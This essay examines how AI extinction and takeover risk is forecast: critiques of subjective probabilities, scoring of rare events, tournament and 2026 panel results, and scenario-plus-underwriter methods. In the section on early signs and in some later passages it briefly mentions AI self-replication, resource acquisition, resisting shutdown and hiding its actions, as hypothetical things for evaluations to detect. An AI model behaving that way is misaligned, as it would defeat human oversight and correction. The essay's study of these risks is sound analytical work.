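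That leaves subjective judgement, which forecasters ask others to trust because of their good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe them. They also read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation. In one story, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. A forecaster who has neither a count of cases nor a tested theory may be basing the probability on a story like this.

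Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction estimates. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they support forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even a long record can fail to show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, forecasting different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent. F is better by construction, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher than G?

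The answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier score it is about a trillion. To see why, call G's floor *ε*:

1. The floor affects only a fraction *ε* of the events.
2. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is on the order of *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier score.
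3. Luck gives each forecast's score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
4. This has to be smaller than F's advantage, so *N* must be on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ or 1/*ε*⁶.

With *ε* = 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion. G could therefore assign a 1 percent probability to every one-in-a-million risk, exaggerating it ten thousandfold, and still have an excellent record.

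Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". Their conclusion depends on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1 percent, and luck on the other questions would cancel out. The number of questions needed would then fall to roughly 100,000 under either rule. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, about 1,000 questions would be enough. That is still a lot of independent rare events. A forecaster who judged floods and bank failures well might also judge AI badly.

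The scoring problem matters much less if the true risk is 10 percent, because G's floor then has no effect. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions also shows errors of this size quickly. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 30 independent events that have a 10 percent chance, about three should happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.3 percent. The thought experiment is therefore a reason to distrust the difference between 1 percent and one in a million. Someone who says 10 percent still faces the other objection, that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI.

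Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic rule pushes estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster does best to stay near the top of the plausible range. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that a risk is one in a million and 40 percent sure that it is 2.5 percent. Under the rule, their best answer is the average, 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, one in a million, might be closer to what we mean by a belief. But the average is the right number for making a decision, because this person faces about a 1 percent chance of disaster given what they know.

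### What the tournament found

The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. These were their probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
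| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months discussing their forecasts, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little danger of an embarrassing result. As support, it reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding has another explanation, though, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming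 ones for later.

The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with largely anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who took part also weren't typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about AI.

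The wording of a question can change the answer far more than debate did. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even an effect a hundred times smaller would lower estimates by a factor of 10,000, far more than the gap between the two medians.

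### Why the two sides disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in spring 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and discussing the subject in writing and on video calls. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

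This stubbornness also appears in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The two groups in the AI study could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their risk estimates for the next thousand years were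 close, with the worried group giving a 40 percent chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics 30 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what humans did to other large animals and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Each side's estimate thus depended on which kind of reasoning it trusted, and eight weeks of argument about AI did little to change that.

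A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the two sides argued differently because of the positions they held. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for using them, and that failing to persuade people with a good record of prediction is a bad sign. In the tournament, however, forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of the risk, which makes the point about persuasion less convincing.

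### Estimates from 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, which is a wider category than extinction or takeover. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates and those of four leading AI models:

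| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Hadshar and the Institute reported that in 2022, on a similar question, the tournament's median expert gave 12 percent by 2100 and its median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. The two panels had different members, so the drop from 12 to 5 percent doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2026 panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

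The AI models' estimates deserve some attention because AI now forecasts ordinary events about as well as the best humans. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The models were probably trained on writing about AI risk, including earlier estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that later forecasters would anchor on published medians, so agreement between the models and the experts is only weak evidence that either is right.

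Other methods give very different results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The Institute's panel gave 0.3 percent by 2030. A gap this large must come at least partly from what each survey counted as a catastrophe, so readers can learn very little from a probability without knowing that definition.

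### Choosing without a number

Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, answers critics of such numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people who decide about complex topics already rely on implicit forecasts, and that the tournament was meant to make these visible. If a policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of a risk whose harm would be *L*, then on a simple comparison of costs and benefits it is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is greater than

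*C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as costly as the policy. The policy is then worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1 percent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never names a number. The tournament's median expert and median superforecaster would both favour the policy, although their estimates differ by a factor of eight. One sceptic in the follow-up study similarly saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of most people dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

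The calculation also depends on *r*, the difference that a policy would make, which a probability of doom leaves out. Nobody has a good estimate of *r*, and you can't tell from a single number for the risk which policies it assumes. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and any cost seems justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

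Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it would hold whether the risk was 10 percent or one in a million.

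Defenders also point out that unprecedented events do happen. Every new kind of event lacks a reference class the first time, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the probability is low or that it's high. The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction had no precedent, but neither did many predicted inventions that nobody ever built.

### Signs that would come sooner

An earlier event might show which side is closer to the truth, even if nobody can score a forecast for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said they would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. But on average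 the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters, one from each group, by only 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Individual participants could learn more. For at least half of the people in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe. For a worried participant who starts at 25 percent, such a question might have a 20 percent chance of a reassuring answer that lowers the estimate to 6.2 percent, and an 80 percent chance of an answer that raises it only to 29.7 percent. An unlikely answer could therefore change the estimate a lot, even though the expected change is small. The groups also wanted different evidence, with the worried participants caring most about alignment research and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

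Another approach is to watch for smaller disasters. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such observable losses. Astronomers can use small asteroids this way because the same physics governs impacts of every size. The panel most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. But a power cut caused by faulty AI software would be evidence about careless engineering, not about whether an AI would try to keep control from humans.

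*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends a portfolio of questions for this reason, including some with clear answers but doubtful relevance and others that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. Tests of whether models resist shutdown or hide what they are doing bear more directly on the takeover argument than incident counts do, but researchers would still need a theory to turn the results into a probability.

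### Separating the story from the probability

A probability can also be accurate and still useless for planning. Harford retells the case of a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. He thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning storytelling and risk estimation to different people. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Independent insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new or improved stories.

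American terrorism insurance is the model for this. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, so the insurers had no past claims to look up.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss over a period *t* is

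*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of disasters in that period and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An analyst who uses only past disasters leaves out every kind that hasn't happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem. In their model, writing stories helps people imagine disasters they hadn't thought of, so underwriters can price them. Under their assumptions, this gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone.

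Dividing the work between writers and underwriters would fix one weakness of scenarios such as AI 2027, in which the same people wrote the plot and judged how plausible it was. Underwriters would have no stake in the story and could compare it with stories about other kinds of catastrophe. They could also ask the writers what might have stopped the disaster, since the proposal calls for stories rich in causes and countermeasures. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters would give an implausible story a low probability.

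It would not give the underwriters a better basis for a takeover probability. They would have no past claims and no tested theory, so they would be making the subjective judgements that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The terrorism exercise doesn't show that they can estimate such a probability, because the insurers assumed the attack and estimated only the losses. Detail may also sway underwriters, as it did the professional forecasters who rated a break in relations after an invasion of Poland as more likely than a break for any reason. Asking one group of underwriters to judge the full story and another to judge only its outcome would show how large this effect is.

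Underwriters normally learn from claims made after they set a price, but they couldn't learn this way from an AI takeover. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, including about disasters nobody has imagined. AI-assisted cyberattacks happen often enough to score forecasts against, so a trial on them could test whether separating the two jobs improves forecasts.
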